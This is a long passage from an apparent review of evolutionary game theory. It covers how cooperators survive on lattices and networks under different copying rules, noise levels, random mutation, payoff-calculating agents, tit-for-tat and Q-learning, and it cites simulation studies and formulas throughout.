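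The same exponent appears in many systems unrelated to games, because it depends only on a few general features. A colony can grow, split or die, but none can arise where there are no cooperators. Physicists call this class of processes directed percolation, and an epidemic close to dying out behaves similarly. The law lets researchers locate a threshold to four decimal places by extrapolating from values of T at which cooperators are still common enough to count. However, the exponent does depend on the kind of network, and Vukov and colleagues found that the share of cooperators falls linearly on random networks.

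The 1998 thresholds overstate how well cooperators survive, because cooperators also earn 1 from playing themselves. An agent with n cooperating neighbours therefore gains by defecting only if n(T − 1) is more than 1. Up to T = 1.25, no agent gains by defecting, so there is no dilemma in that range. Even at T = 1.6644, an agent with fewer than two cooperating neighbours earns more by cooperating. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, found that cooperators on the same lattice without self-play can withstand a temptation of at most 1.078, whatever the noise.

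### The most favourable noise level

In 2005, Szabó and colleagues left out self-play and measured how the highest temptation T at which cooperators survive changes with the noise K. On the square lattice, this threshold peaks near K = 0.32. It falls to 1, which amounts to no temptation, both when copying follows payoffs perfectly and when copying ignores them. For a fixed T between 1 and the peak, cooperators therefore die out at low noise, coexist with defectors at intermediate noise, and die out again at high noise.

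They then tried other networks in which everyone has four neighbours. On the Kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, the result was completely different. Cooperators tolerated the highest temptation, 3/2, at zero noise, and any noise reduced it. Vukov and colleagues extended the comparison to random networks:

| Network, four neighbours per agent | Triangles | Highest tolerated T as noise goes to 0 | Most favourable noise |
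| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square lattice | None | 1 | about 0.32 |
| Groups of four, all linked within the group, one link each to another group | Inside groups only | 1 | about the same |
| Random network | Almost none | 1 | about 0.37 |
| Kagome lattice | Linked corner to corner throughout | 3/2 | 0 |
| Random network of triangles | Linked corner to corner throughout | 3/2 | 0 |

Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperators survive without noise when overlapping triangles span the whole network. Having many triangles is not enough. The network of four-agent groups has more triangles than the Kagome lattice, but they are not connected to one another. The triangular lattice, with six neighbours per agent, and the square lattice with eight fit the conjecture. So do the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles and where cooperators die out at zero noise. The exception they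 found is a line of agents linked to their nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Its triangles overlap along its whole length, but the outcome jumps straight from all cooperators to all defectors.

The growth of a small cluster shows why triangles matter. Three cooperators in a triangle on the Kagome lattice, surrounded by defectors, each earn 2. One of them, Ann, also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, Bob and Cyd, who each earn T from her. At low noise, Bob copies Ann as long as T is below 2. Ann now earns 3, Bob earns 1, and Cyd earns 2T from her two cooperating neighbours. Bob may well copy Cyd and defect again. But Cyd is also Ann's neighbour, and if 2T is less than 3, she can copy Ann first. The second triangle is then complete, and all its members earn at least 2. Vukov and colleagues use this argument to explain the limit of 3/2.

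On the square lattice, the same growth fails. In a two-by-two block of cooperators, each member also earns 2. If a defector beside the block switches, the member it joins now earns 3. But the defector next to both the newcomer and the block now touches two cooperators, the newcomer and a different block member, who still earns only 2. This defector earns 2T, more than either of those cooperators, so without noise it never switches and they may copy it.

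Some noise in copying fixes this, because it weakens the effect of small payoff differences much more than that of large ones. At T = 1.05, the block recruits its newcomer with a payoff advantage of 0.95, while the defector beside the newcomer has an advantage of only 0.1 over the block.

| Noise K | Chance that the defector copies the block (gap 0.95) | Chance that the block copies the defector (gap 0.1) |
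| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | more than 0.999 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

At K = 0.32, the block still reliably gains members. When the defector compares itself with its slightly poorer neighbour in the block, it copies that neighbour 42% of the time, which completes a larger block. At K = 10, even the cooperators' large advantage has little effect on copying. This fits the explanation of Vukov and colleagues, who attribute the benefit of noise to occasional copying of a cooperator who earns less.

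Loops in the network hurt cooperators at higher noise, because a defector between two branches of the same cluster can exploit both. Cooperators therefore do best on the random network without triangles, among these networks, when K is above about 0.4.

Szolnoki and colleagues tested what happens when strictness can also spread by copying. Each agent had its own noise level, and a revising agent used separate random draws to decide whether to copy a neighbour's strategy and whether to copy its noise level. On a lattice of a million agents at T = 1.05, only one of five starting noise levels was left after about 1,000 rounds. It was close to the level that would support the most cooperators if everyone shared it. This selection needs both strategies to be present. In a run with three starting levels, none of which let cooperators survive, the cooperators died out, after which everyone earned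 the same and the noise levels drifted at random.

Misjudging payoffs also loosens copying, but its effect differs from that of a higher K. Zhang and colleagues had agents multiply every payoff they observed by a random factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Without these errors, cooperators died out at T = 1.1 and K = 0.1, and changing K would not have saved them because T was above the limit of 1.078 for their survival. With the errors, cooperators survived once α exceeded about 0.18, and defectors died out above 0.64. The errors are proportional to payoffs, so an agent who earns nothing is never misjudged, whereas K affects every comparison equally.

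### Why cooperators survive when selection never favours them

All these simulations use pairwise comparison, the rule under which weak selection never favours a single cooperator, however large the benefit. The two results differ in the strength of selection, in the game and in what counts as success.

The strength of selection matters most. A noise of 0.32 with summed payoffs corresponds to 0.08 with averaged payoffs. Allen and colleagues tested their formulas at K = 40, which is 500 times the averaged-payoff value. According to Roca and colleagues, the small gains that cooperators make under such loose copying spread thinly over the population and do not help the neighbourhood that produced them. Under strict copying, the gains stay local and colonies form. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues includes two simulations of 10,000 agents under the death-birth rule. The population drifted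 quickly to uniformity at K = 100, much as if payoffs did not matter, but settled into a lasting mixture at K = 10.

The simulations agree with the formulas where the two overlap, because the highest temptation at which cooperators survive on the square lattice also falls to 1 as K grows. *Evolutionary game theory* concludes that outcomes under strong and weak selection are not comparable, and that weak selection suppresses most of the network's influence. *Universality of weak selection* also notes that spatial structure generally matters less under weak selection.

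The choice of game matters less. When payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1, a donation game with a temptation of 1.05 has b = 21c, and a cooperator loses 0.05 to each defecting neighbour. In the weak dilemma it loses nothing, which makes survival easier, but the earlier analysis showed that weak selection does not favour cooperators there either. Roca and colleagues cite Ohtsuki and Nowak's result that, on large random networks, pairwise comparison under weak selection has the same outcome as a well-mixed population playing a slightly harsher game. For the weak dilemma with four neighbours and T = 1.05, the temptation in that harsher game is 1.075 and a cooperator loses 0.025 when it meets a defector, so the network makes things slightly worse for cooperators.

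The formulas count cooperation as successful if a single cooperator takes over more often than 1 time in N. Allen and colleagues checked the formulas with 500,000 runs per network, each starting with a single cooperator. The lattice simulations start with half the agents cooperating and count cooperation as successful if any cooperators are left. A setting can easily pass the second test and fail the first. At T = 1.05 and K = 0.32, a lone cooperator on the square lattice earns nothing while its neighbours earn 1.05 each, and 96% of the time it switches to defection before anyone copies it. If cooperation does spread, the usual outcome is a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. When cooperators are a small minority in that mixture, it is much more likely to end in universal defection than in universal cooperation, if it ends at all.

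A stricter test is whether cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* applies this test to a game in which exploited cooperators lose T − 1, as in the donation game. It averages results over 4,000 rounds after a warm-up of 2,000. When agents rarely changed strategy for outside reasons, stricter copying made it easier for cooperators to reach half on networks with hubs. Strictness made little difference on networks where agents had similar numbers of neighbours. Most of the lattice mixtures near the extinction threshold would fail this test.

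### How much depends on the copying rule

The weak dilemma with T between 1 and 1.078 is very mild, so Roca and colleagues varied two payoffs at once. T ran from 0 to 2, and S, the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector, ran from −1 to 1. That gave 1,681 games, and those with T above 1 and S below 0 are prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers simulated each game 100 times with 10,000 agents, on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours and on random networks, under several copying rules.

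In the prisoner's dilemma, only best-neighbour copying produced substantial cooperation, mostly on the lattices with six and eight neighbours, which contain triangles. The benefit practically disappeared under the rules that involve chance. One of these rules copies only better-paid neighbours, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff, and under it the lattices had a negligible effect on prisoner's dilemmas. Logistic copying at K = 0.1 on the eight-neighbour lattice gave results much like those of this rule. The authors reject the established view that lattices reliably help cooperators in this game.

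This is consistent with the results of Szabó and colleagues. Roca and colleagues sampled T in steps of 0.05, so only one of their sampled points, T = 1.05 with S = 0, falls in the range where cooperators survive on the four-neighbour lattice. That range is a thin strip at the edge of the prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who cites the lattice as a general explanation of cooperation is relying either on that strip or on best-neighbour copying.

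Best-neighbour copying is so much more effective because it protects cooperators who earn less than the defectors beside them. In a three-by-three block of cooperators in the weak dilemma with eight neighbours, the centre cooperator touches all the others and earns 8. Each defector outside touches at most three cooperators, so it earns at most 3T. As long as T is below 8/3, the centre is the highest-earning neighbour of every cooperator on the rim, so they all keep cooperating, even though they may earn less than the defectors next to them. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) cites this result for any rectangular block at least three agents wide, at T between 5/3 and 8/3. Under pairwise comparison, a rim cooperator might compare itself with a defector instead of the centre, and the block would erode.

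In the eight-neighbour version of the 1998 model, cooperators and defectors compete up to T = 2 under strict copying. When Szabó and Tőke used logistic copying instead, cooperators died out before T reached 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried, the lowest of which was 0.02.

### Mixing best-neighbour copying with a slower rule

In their 2009 study of imperfect imitation, Roca and colleagues found that small departures from best-neighbour copying can help cooperators a great deal. Their agents use best-neighbour copying in some revisions and a slower rule in the rest. Under the slower rule, an agent looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earns more, copies it with a probability proportional to the payoff gap.

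The main example is a fairly harsh prisoner's dilemma, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.7, played by 10,000 agents with eight neighbours each. Half of them cooperated at the start. Everyone ended up defecting under either rule alone, but nearly everyone ended up cooperating under a wide range of mixtures of the two.

The explanation lies at the edge of a cluster, where these agents matter:

| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
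| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator deep inside the cluster | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator on a straight edge | 5 | 2.9 |
| Defector facing a straight edge | 3 | 3.3 |
| Defector facing an edge with a dent | 2 | 2.2 |
| Cooperator behind the start of a new row | 6 | 4.6 |
| Defector next to the start of a new row | 4 | 4.4 |

With best-neighbour copying alone, a straight edge between cooperators and defectors does not move. The cooperators on the edge keep cooperating because neighbouring inner cooperators earn 8. The defectors facing them keep defecting because they earn 3.3, more than the 2.9 earned by any neighbouring cooperator.

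A cooperator on the edge that follows the slower rule once may compare itself with one of the defectors opposite and copy it, although the chance is only about 1%. This leaves a dent in the edge, which usually closes at once because the new defector earns 5.5 and sees inner cooperators earning 6.3. While the dent stays open, the defectors opposite have one fewer cooperator to exploit, and their payoff drops from 3.3 to 2.2. One of them can see a cooperator further along the edge that still earns 2.9. If that defector also uses the slower rule, it may copy this cooperator, which puts a single cooperator in front of the old edge.

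From here, best-neighbour copying is enough to advance the cluster by a whole row. The defector next to the newcomer, on the side away from the dent, earns 4.4. The cooperator behind that defector now has six cooperating neighbours and earns 4.6, so the defector switches. The next defector along the edge is then in the same position, and the switching continues along the edge. Under the slower rule, cooperators gain ground only after the rule has led one of them to defect.

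The process needs two slow revisions in quick succession, so its frequency is proportional to the square of the slower rule's share. It is 100 times rarer at a share of 1% than at 10%, and the time to reach the final state grows without limit as the share approaches zero. If the share is too large, edges become rough and no longer advance row by row.

The payoffs also determine where the effect stops. A straight edge advances without help if 5 + 3S is more than 3T, and a new row spreads if 6 + 2S is more than 4T. At S = −0.7, the limits on T are 0.97 and 1.15, so cooperators need the new row in a prisoner's dilemma, where T is above 1. At S = 0, the limits are 1.67 and 1.5, so a straight edge does better undisturbed. The two limits cross at S = −1/3. The mixture therefore extends cooperation to games in which cooperators lose a lot when exploited, and it can reduce cooperation in the weak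 dilemma that most lattice studies use. Roca and colleagues found another limit at T = 4/3, above which the irregular edges let defectors invade.

Within these limits, the effect is fairly robust. It appeared when agents revised one at a time and when other rules replaced the slower one, even copying that ignored payoffs, as long as it was rare. Populations of 2,500, 10,000 and 40,000 agents gave very similar results when the slower rule's share was above 0.2. The effect also appeared on scale-free networks, but there its size depended strongly on whether agents revised together or one at a time.

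### Mixing in payoff-blind copying

Vilone and colleagues varied the share q of payoff-blind copying from near 0 to near 1 on networks without a lattice's geometry. Their 3,000 agents had an average of about 5 or 8.5 neighbours, and the links were either random or concentrated on hubs. The temptation was 1.4, and two defectors each earned P, which ranged from 0 to 0.5. The higher P is, the less agents lose when they all defect.

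In most settings, the population ended up uniform, so the "share of cooperators" in the published graphs is the share of about 1,000 runs that ended with everyone cooperating. With five neighbours and P = 0.05, adding a little blind copying to best-neighbour copying raised this share slightly, but the share fell towards zero as q approached 1. Cooperation was possible in more settings when players had fewer neighbours, and defectors won at high P.

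Blind copying has this unifying effect because it acts only where the two strategies meet. An agent whose neighbours all use its own strategy cannot change by copying them. Blind copying therefore breaks up frozen boundaries between cooperators and defectors without creating new ones. Random changes of strategy, by contrast, can put a defector in the middle of a cluster of cooperators.

The exception is a region with low P and high q, which produces the long-lived mixture described earlier. Vilone and colleagues suggest that defectors gain very little there, so the few payoff-based revisions remove cooperators slowly and leave some for others to copy blindly.

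The results changed when agents used other rules for their payoff-based revisions, and the lasting mixture disappeared in every setting:

| Rule for payoff-based revisions | Effect of adding payoff-blind copying |
| --- | --- |
| Copy the best-paid neighbour | A little helps; most settings end uniform, but some keep a lasting mixture |
| Pick a random neighbour and copy it if it earns more, with a probability proportional to the gap | Cooperators win at most 15% of runs, and fewer as q rises |
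| Copy a neighbour chosen in proportion to its payoff | Cooperators gain slightly or at least do not lose; the winner is close to random, with a bias towards defectors |

Vilone and colleagues conclude that blind copying helps cooperators fairly generally only if agents otherwise look at their whole neighbourhood. The harm under the second rule is hard to reconcile with the lattice results of Roca and colleagues unless the kind of copying that blind copying replaces matters more than the amount of blind copying. On the lattice, a few careless revisions helped because agents copying their best neighbour turned each irregularity into a new row of cooperators. Agents that look at one random neighbour at a time cannot do that reliably.

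## Analysis and simulation: copying combined with agents' own trials

Nearly all the agents discussed so far change strategy only by copying another agent. People and machines also switch at random, work out for themselves which strategy would do well, or try a strategy and see how well it does. In this section, "probability of imitation" means the imitation share, which is the probability that a revising agent copies instead of doing one of these things. All agents revise equally often, and the links between them never change.

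Whether less imitation helps cooperators depends on what agents do when they are not copying and on how well cooperators would do under copying alone.

### Random changes of strategy

The simplest alternative to copying is to choose at random, which biologists call mutation. *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs* (Allen, Traulsen and colleagues, 2012) derives its effect on networks where everyone has k neighbours. Agents play the donation game and follow the death-birth rule under weak selection, except that in a share u of revisions the agent chooses between the two strategies by coin toss, so the imitation share is 1 − u. As in the earlier comparison of individual and group copying, selection favours cooperators if they make up more than half of the population in the long run.

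Without random choices, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has. Random choices reduce this advantage. Let q be the chance that two neighbours got their strategies from a common ancestor with no random choice on the way. When a revising agent looks at its neighbours, the cooperators among them have (k − 1)q more cooperators among their other neighbours than the defectors have. This advantage must make up for a cost paid to all k neighbours, so on a large network with few short loops the critical ratio is

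k / [(k − 1)q], where q = [k − √(k² − 4(1 − u)²(k − 1))] / [2(1 − u)(k − 1)].

With u = 0, q is 1/(k − 1) and the ratio is k, the simple rule. For small u, the ratio is about k + uk²/(k − 2). A more general formula in the same paper covers lattices. For four neighbours per agent in a very large population, the two formulas give:

| Share of random choices, u | Extra cooperating neighbours of a cooperator, few short loops | Critical ratio, few short loops | Critical ratio, square lattice |
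| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 10.1 | 12.8 |

Random choices harm cooperators more on a lattice than on a network with few loops. Two walks traced back from neighbouring agents on a lattice always meet eventually, but sometimes only after a very long time. A longer history is more likely to contain a random choice. On a network with few loops, the walks mostly meet early or never. Allen and colleagues simulated 400 agents, and the results agreed well with the formulas. They also proved that under the birth-death rule, selection does not favour cooperators at any rate of random choice.

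These effects are modest because copying is already nearly random under weak selection. When copying depends more strongly on payoffs, a few random changes matter much more. Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, simulated about 1,000 agents with four neighbours each, using pairwise comparison with K = 0.1 and summed payoffs. After each revision, the agent flipped to the opposite strategy with a small probability. The temptation was 1.005 and an exploited cooperator lost 0.005, equivalent to a donation game with b about 200 times c. Flipping after 1% of revisions reduced the long-run share of cooperators from 55% to 28% on a square lattice, and from 58% to 41% on random networks. Under weak selection and the death-birth rule, the same rate of flipping would raise the threshold for b/c on the lattice only from 4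 to about 4.4.

Agents flip to defection and to cooperation equally often, but the effects differ. An agent inside a cluster of cooperators who flips to defection earns 4.02, while the cooperators beside it drop to about 3, so any who compare themselves with it almost certainly copy it. An agent who flips to cooperation among defectors earns slightly less than zero and soon switches back.

One result from Ichinose and colleagues suggests that mutation can help cooperation when cooperators start as a minority, although they conclude that it always harms cooperation. On scale-free networks with T = 1.25 and K = 10, the outcome without flips depended on the starting share of cooperators. Populations that began with 80% cooperators ended with 97% on average. Of 500 runs that began with 20%, 407 ended with no cooperators and 93 with only cooperators, an average of 19%. With 1% flips, populations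 settled at about 47% from either start.

### Copiers and calculators

Agents who decide for themselves would normally use a better method than choosing at random. In the model of Amaral and Javarone, a fixed fraction α of agents are calculators, who work out whether the opposite strategy would have earned a higher payoff. The rest always copy, so the imitation share is 1 − α. Both kinds use the logistic formula with K = 0.1.

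In a well-mixed population, their equation for the share of cooperators x can be written as

dx/dt = −(1 − α) x(1 − x) tanh(g/2K) + α(p − x), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(g/K)).

The term multiplied by 1 − α is the earlier equation for copying alone, where g is the payoff advantage of defectors. The term multiplied by α pulls x towards p, the chance that a calculator chooses to cooperate.

In the weak dilemma, g is (T − 1)x. If T is above 1, cooperators die out under copying alone, but some survive when there are calculators. With T = 1.4, the equation gives a long-run share of 13% cooperators if a tenth of the agents calculate, 22% if half do and 26% if all do, so a tenth is enough to reach half the share found with calculators alone. Below T = 1, where mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than defecting against a cooperator, copying alone leads to full cooperation and calculators only reduce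 it. At T = 1, the share of cooperators settles at one half for any α above zero.

Calculators keep cooperating above T = 1 because, in the weak dilemma, an agent surrounded by defectors earns zero whether it cooperates or defects, so it chooses between them with equal probability.

On a square lattice, adding calculators can instead reduce cooperation. Amaral and Javarone simulated 10,000 agents, half of them cooperators at the start. For T between about 0.8 and 1.04, an even mix of copiers and calculators cooperated less than either copiers alone or calculators alone. Above 1.04, where copying alone eliminates cooperators on this lattice, more calculators always increased cooperation.

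The logistic formula shows what goes wrong near T = 1.04. A calculator's chance of choosing to cooperate depends on how many of its neighbours cooperate:

| Cooperating neighbours | Gain from defecting | Chance that a calculator chooses to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 17% |

Calculators are thus most likely to defect where cooperators are clustered. A calculator who defects in the middle of a cluster earns 4.16, and each cooperator beside it then earns 3. If one of these cooperators is a copier and compares itself with the calculator, it almost certainly switches to defection, so calculators start the spread of defection inside clusters. In a region of defectors, half of the calculators cooperate at any moment, but a lone cooperator earns nothing, so its neighbours don't copy it.

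At T = 1, calculators are indifferent whatever their neighbours do, so they behave exactly like agents who choose at random. As α goes from 0 to 0.2, the number of copiers who defect rises, even though there are fewer copiers. Snapshots of the lattice show compact clusters of cooperators when 10% of the agents calculate, and scattered ones when 70% do. In this range of T, copiers defect more often than calculators, so most of the loss of cooperation comes from copiers imitating the calculators' defection rather than from the calculators themselves.

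The dip also appeared on a triangular lattice, for T between 0.95 and 1.25, and near T = 1 on random and scale-free networks with an average of 2.7 neighbours. Part of the dip lies below T = 1, where there is no dilemma. When Amaral and Javarone let exploited cooperators lose something, as in a full prisoner's dilemma, mixing the two kinds of agent made almost no difference, except close to the weak dilemma. They describe the effect as occurring only near the point where copying alone stops supporting cooperators.

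In *Imitate or innovate*, a related model also from 2018, copying competes with agents' own trials. The paper finds that small changes in payoffs can decide which does better, and that the order can reverse several times as a single payoff varies, even though the game remains the same type of dilemma.

### Trying a strategy and waiting for the result

Calculators assume that their neighbours won't change their behaviour. But if the neighbours copy, an agent who starts to defect may soon have fewer cooperators around it. In *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*, Hou, She and colleagues (2025) model agents who learn this from experience, to explain why laboratory experiments with people on networks have given conflicting results.

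Agents play the donation game with their k neighbours and add up the payoffs. At each step, one random agent revises its strategy. With probability 1 − P, the imitation share, it copies a neighbour by the death-birth rule. With probability P, it switches to the opposite strategy for a trial period, while the other agents continue to revise. At the end of the trial, it compares its payoffs during the trial with its payoff beforehand and keeps the new strategy only if it did better. An agent selected again before its trial ends makes a fresh decision. Selection favours cooperators if their long-run share exceeds one half.

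Suppose an agent judges a trial by its last payoff. A defector who tries cooperating incurs an extra cost of ck, so the trial succeeds only if the agent has gained more than ck/b cooperating neighbours. A cooperator who tries defecting saves ck and goes back only if it has lost at least ck/b cooperating neighbours. In a very short trial, neighbours have no time to react, so the agent always ends up defecting. After a long trial, some of them will have copied the agent. If b/c is above k, then ck/b is below 1, and one neighbour copying the agent is enough to make it choose cooperation.

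Hou and colleagues found in their calculations and simulations that cooperation nearly vanished when trials were short. The critical ratio fell as trials got longer, and came close to k when agents gave later payoffs much more weight than early ones. A higher P raised the critical ratio. So as long as all agents experiment equally often, experimenting can at best match pure copying, for which the threshold is k.

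Only one agent revises per step, so whether a trial is long depends on the size of the population. In a population of 500, a trial of 500 steps gives each neighbour one chance to revise on average. The probability that the agent running the trial is not picked again before it ends is (1 − 1/N)^T, where N is the population size and T is the length of the trial. Here that is 37%. Trials long enough for neighbours to react several times would therefore rarely finish.

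Hou and colleagues report that the critical ratio falls if agents experiment less when they are doing well. With four neighbours per agent and trials of 500 steps, it falls below k/2, or 2. Their explanation is that payoffs come only from cooperating neighbours, so agents with low payoffs are mostly surrounded by defectors, and experiments then break up clusters of defectors more than clusters of cooperators.

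However, the rule printed in the August 2025 preprint is P = P₀ × (number of cooperating neighbours)/k, with P₀ = 0.05 in the main example. This makes agents experiment more when they have more cooperating neighbours, and so a higher payoff, which is the opposite of the preprint's description. The rule P = P₀ × (number of defecting neighbours)/k would match the description. The explanation also fits the description, so the printed formula may be a mistake. Hou and colleagues have published their program, so rerunning it with each rule would show which one produces a threshold below k/2. Until someone does this, the claim that experimenting can do better than pure copying is uncertain.

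A satisfied agent might also stop copying, and this has a different effect. In Kroumi (2020), in *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs*, a revising agent first compares its payoff with the level it aspires to. The better it is doing, the more likely it is to keep its strategy, and otherwise it copies by the death-birth rule. For the donation game in a large population, Kroumi's condition under weak selection reduces to

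2b/k − 3c + (defectors' aspiration − cooperators' aspiration) > 0.

If everyone aspires to the same payoff, the critical ratio is 3k/2 instead of k. Cooperators bear a cost, so they are satisfied less often and abandon their strategy more often. If defectors aspire to at least 3c more than cooperators do, selection favours cooperators for any b, even in a well-mixed population, because dissatisfied defectors keep reconsidering their strategy. Satisfaction thus hurts cooperators when it makes agents copy less, but in the account of Hou and colleagues it helps them because it makes agents experiment less.

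### Copying mixed with tit-for-tat

Agents can also respond to how others treat them. Under tit-for-tat, an agent does to each partner what that partner did last time. This is not copying in the sense used so far, since it ignores payoffs and applies to each neighbour separately. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined tit-for-tat with pairwise comparison in *Emergence of cooperation in a population with bimodal response behaviors*.

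Their agents may cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others. An agent that copies adopts a neighbour's overall rate of cooperation, such as three times in four, and then cooperates with each of its own neighbours with that probability. The game is the weak dilemma on a square lattice of about a million agents, with averaged payoffs and K = 0.025. On its own, copying supports cooperation only for T below about 1.037, as in simpler lattice models. With tit-for-tat alone, half of all moves are cooperative, the same as at the start. When two neighbours both play tit-for-tat and revise one at a time, the first to revise matches the other, and the pair then stays in mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

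A mixture of the two rules produced more cooperation than either rule alone. Ma and colleagues permanently assigned each agent one of the rules at T = 1.2, where copying alone leaves no cooperation. Cooperation peaked at about 86% of moves, when 52% of agents played tit-for-tat.

In a mixed population, tit-for-tat players in cooperative pairs earn more than those in hostile ones, so neighbouring copiers tend to copy their cooperation. The tit-for-tat players around these copiers then cooperate in return, which raises payoffs further. Too many copiers form large blocks in which defection spreads as usual, but with too few, many pairs of tit-for-tat players remain locked in defection. When the share of tit-for-tat players, ω, is above its best value, every copier cooperates and the only defection left is between tit-for-tat players. A fraction ω² of the links join two tit-for-tat players, and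 half of these are locked in defection, so the share of cooperative moves is 1 − ω²/2.

The gain also occurs in a well-mixed population, for which Ma and colleagues derive the best share of tit-for-tat players as √2(T − 1)/[√2(T − 1) + 1], or 22% at T = 1.2. In this respect, the gain depends more on reciprocity than on clusters, and the network mainly changes how many tit-for-tat players are needed. On networks with hubs, fewer were enough if they occupied the hubs.

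If each agent instead chose between the two rules at random in every revision, the population reached full cooperation over a wide range of mixtures. No pair stayed locked in defection, because one of the two eventually copied a cooperative neighbour. The population could reach full cooperation even when agents almost always played tit-for-tat, though it took a long time.

### Copying mixed with reinforcement learning

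In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, repeating actions that have brought good results. Most of these studies use Q-learning, which gives each agent a table with a score for each action in each situation. The agent usually takes the action with the higher score but occasionally picks one at random. After each round it adjusts the score for what it just did, using the payoff it received and the best score available in its new situation. Hou and colleagues' agents copy a neighbour in some of their revisions, whereas a Q-learner never copies anyone and ignores what its neighbours earn.

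Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, mixed Q-learners with agents they call tit-for-tat players. Each of these agents copies the last move of one random neighbour, regardless of payoffs, and plays it against all its neighbours. The 10,000 agents play a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1 on a square lattice, and all update at the same time. A Q-learner's table has ten states, defined by its own last move and how many of its four neighbours cooperated.

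| Payoff-blind copiers | Long-run share of cooperators |
| --- | --- |
| None, all Q-learners | 29% |
| Half | 86% |
| More than 80%, but not all | Close to 100% |
| All | 50%, the starting level |

A very small number of Q-learners was enough to raise cooperation in a population of blind copiers from half to almost full, which is why Sheng and colleagues call them catalysts. Snapshots showed no obvious clusters of cooperators, so the usual explanation, network reciprocity, doesn't apply.

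Q-learners cooperate when their neighbours copy them. A Q-learner with four cooperating neighbours that defects for one round gains c from each of them, or 0.4 in total. In the next round, each neighbour who copies blindly has a one-quarter chance of picking this agent as its model, and each neighbour who switches to defection reduces the agent's payoff by 1.1. The learners value the next round at 90% of the current one, so the expected loss is about 0.25 for each copier among the neighbours. This effect alone therefore outweighs the gain from defecting only when there are at least two copiers. Sheng and colleagues found the same pattern in the learners' tables. Learners with no copiers beside them preferred to defect in every situation, those with one began to cooperate, and those with two or more preferred to cooperate in every situation.

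Cooperation was even higher when all agents switched at random between the two rules, and it stayed high when agents switched whenever their payoff fell. In the second case, about half the population used each rule at any time. Over long runs, cooperation occasionally dipped. Some Q-learners learned that defecting in a cooperative neighbourhood gave a higher payoff, and others followed, until the blind copiers spread defection and it no longer did.

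Agents who respond to others by a fixed rule can also reduce cooperation. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) mixed Q-learners with threshold agents, who cooperate only if enough members of their neighbourhood of five, themselves included, cooperated in the previous round. Agents in this model do not copy payoffs or strategies. Replacing Q-learners with threshold agents raised cooperation when the threshold was two or fewer cooperators and lowered it when the threshold was four. With a threshold of three, cooperation peaked when about 30% of agents were threshold agents. Up to that share, Q-learners cooperated more in order to meet the threshold, but beyond it too many threshold agents were neighbours and locked each other into defection.

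A requirement of three had a much more abrupt effect when agents in the model of Zhao and colleagues switched between the rules at random. Cooperation fell from 75% to 25% when agents used the threshold rule in about 33% of rounds, and to zero when they used it in about 41%. Random switching removed the deadlocks in the model of Ma and colleagues, but in this model it made the whole population fragile.

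### Replacing copying with reinforcement learning

Some researchers would drop copying altogether. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that models based on copying often fail to predict what people do in experiments, and that agents often can't realistically see what others earn, which they need to do to copy the successful. In reinforcement learning, an agent needs only its own payoffs and whatever it can observe of its surroundings.

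In the studies Zheng and colleagues review, learners cooperate most when they give weight to past experience and future payoffs, and tend to defect when they forget quickly or care only about the present. They also report that networks can help learners, but only if agents play with and learn from overlapping sets of neighbours. In a public goods game on a lattice, Q-learners who could observe whether most agents around them were cooperators or defectors sustained cooperation at a considerably lower multiplier than agents who copied by the logistic formula.

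In the game of Sheng and colleagues with a temptation of 1.1, copying by pairwise comparison would leave no cooperators on the square lattice at any noise, since they survive only up to a temptation of 1.078 even in the weak dilemma, where exploited cooperators lose nothing. A population of Q-learners alone kept 29% cooperators. Completely replacing payoff-based copying can therefore help cooperators.

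How much the combination helps depends on details that are hard to justify from evidence. Zhao and colleagues used the same game, lattice size and learning settings as Sheng and colleagues, but their Q-learners alone reached 47%. The main difference is that Zhao and colleagues' agents see only the total number of cooperators in the neighbourhood, themselves included, and not their own last move separately. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of observable situations strongly affects the results, and that too much information may exceed what real individuals can remember and use. They think the choice between copying and individual learning depends on the question, and note that copying suits biological inheritance well.

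### When less copying helps cooperators

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from whether cooperators would survive under copying alone. If copying alone removes all cooperators, almost any other way of revising strategies, even a coin toss, leaves more of them. Calculators have this effect on the lattice above T = 1.04. If copying alone maintains clusters of cooperators, agents who act without regard to the clusters tend to break them up, as happens with calculators just below T = 1.04 and on the lattices of Ichinose and colleagues.

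The results also depend on how success is measured. Allen and colleagues, like Hou and colleagues, ask whether cooperators make up more than half of the population. Random choice alone can never produce such a majority, because it only pulls the share of cooperators towards one half. Amaral and Javarone report the share itself. By their measure, having 26% cooperators instead of none is an improvement, but by the other papers' test, selection favours defectors in that population.

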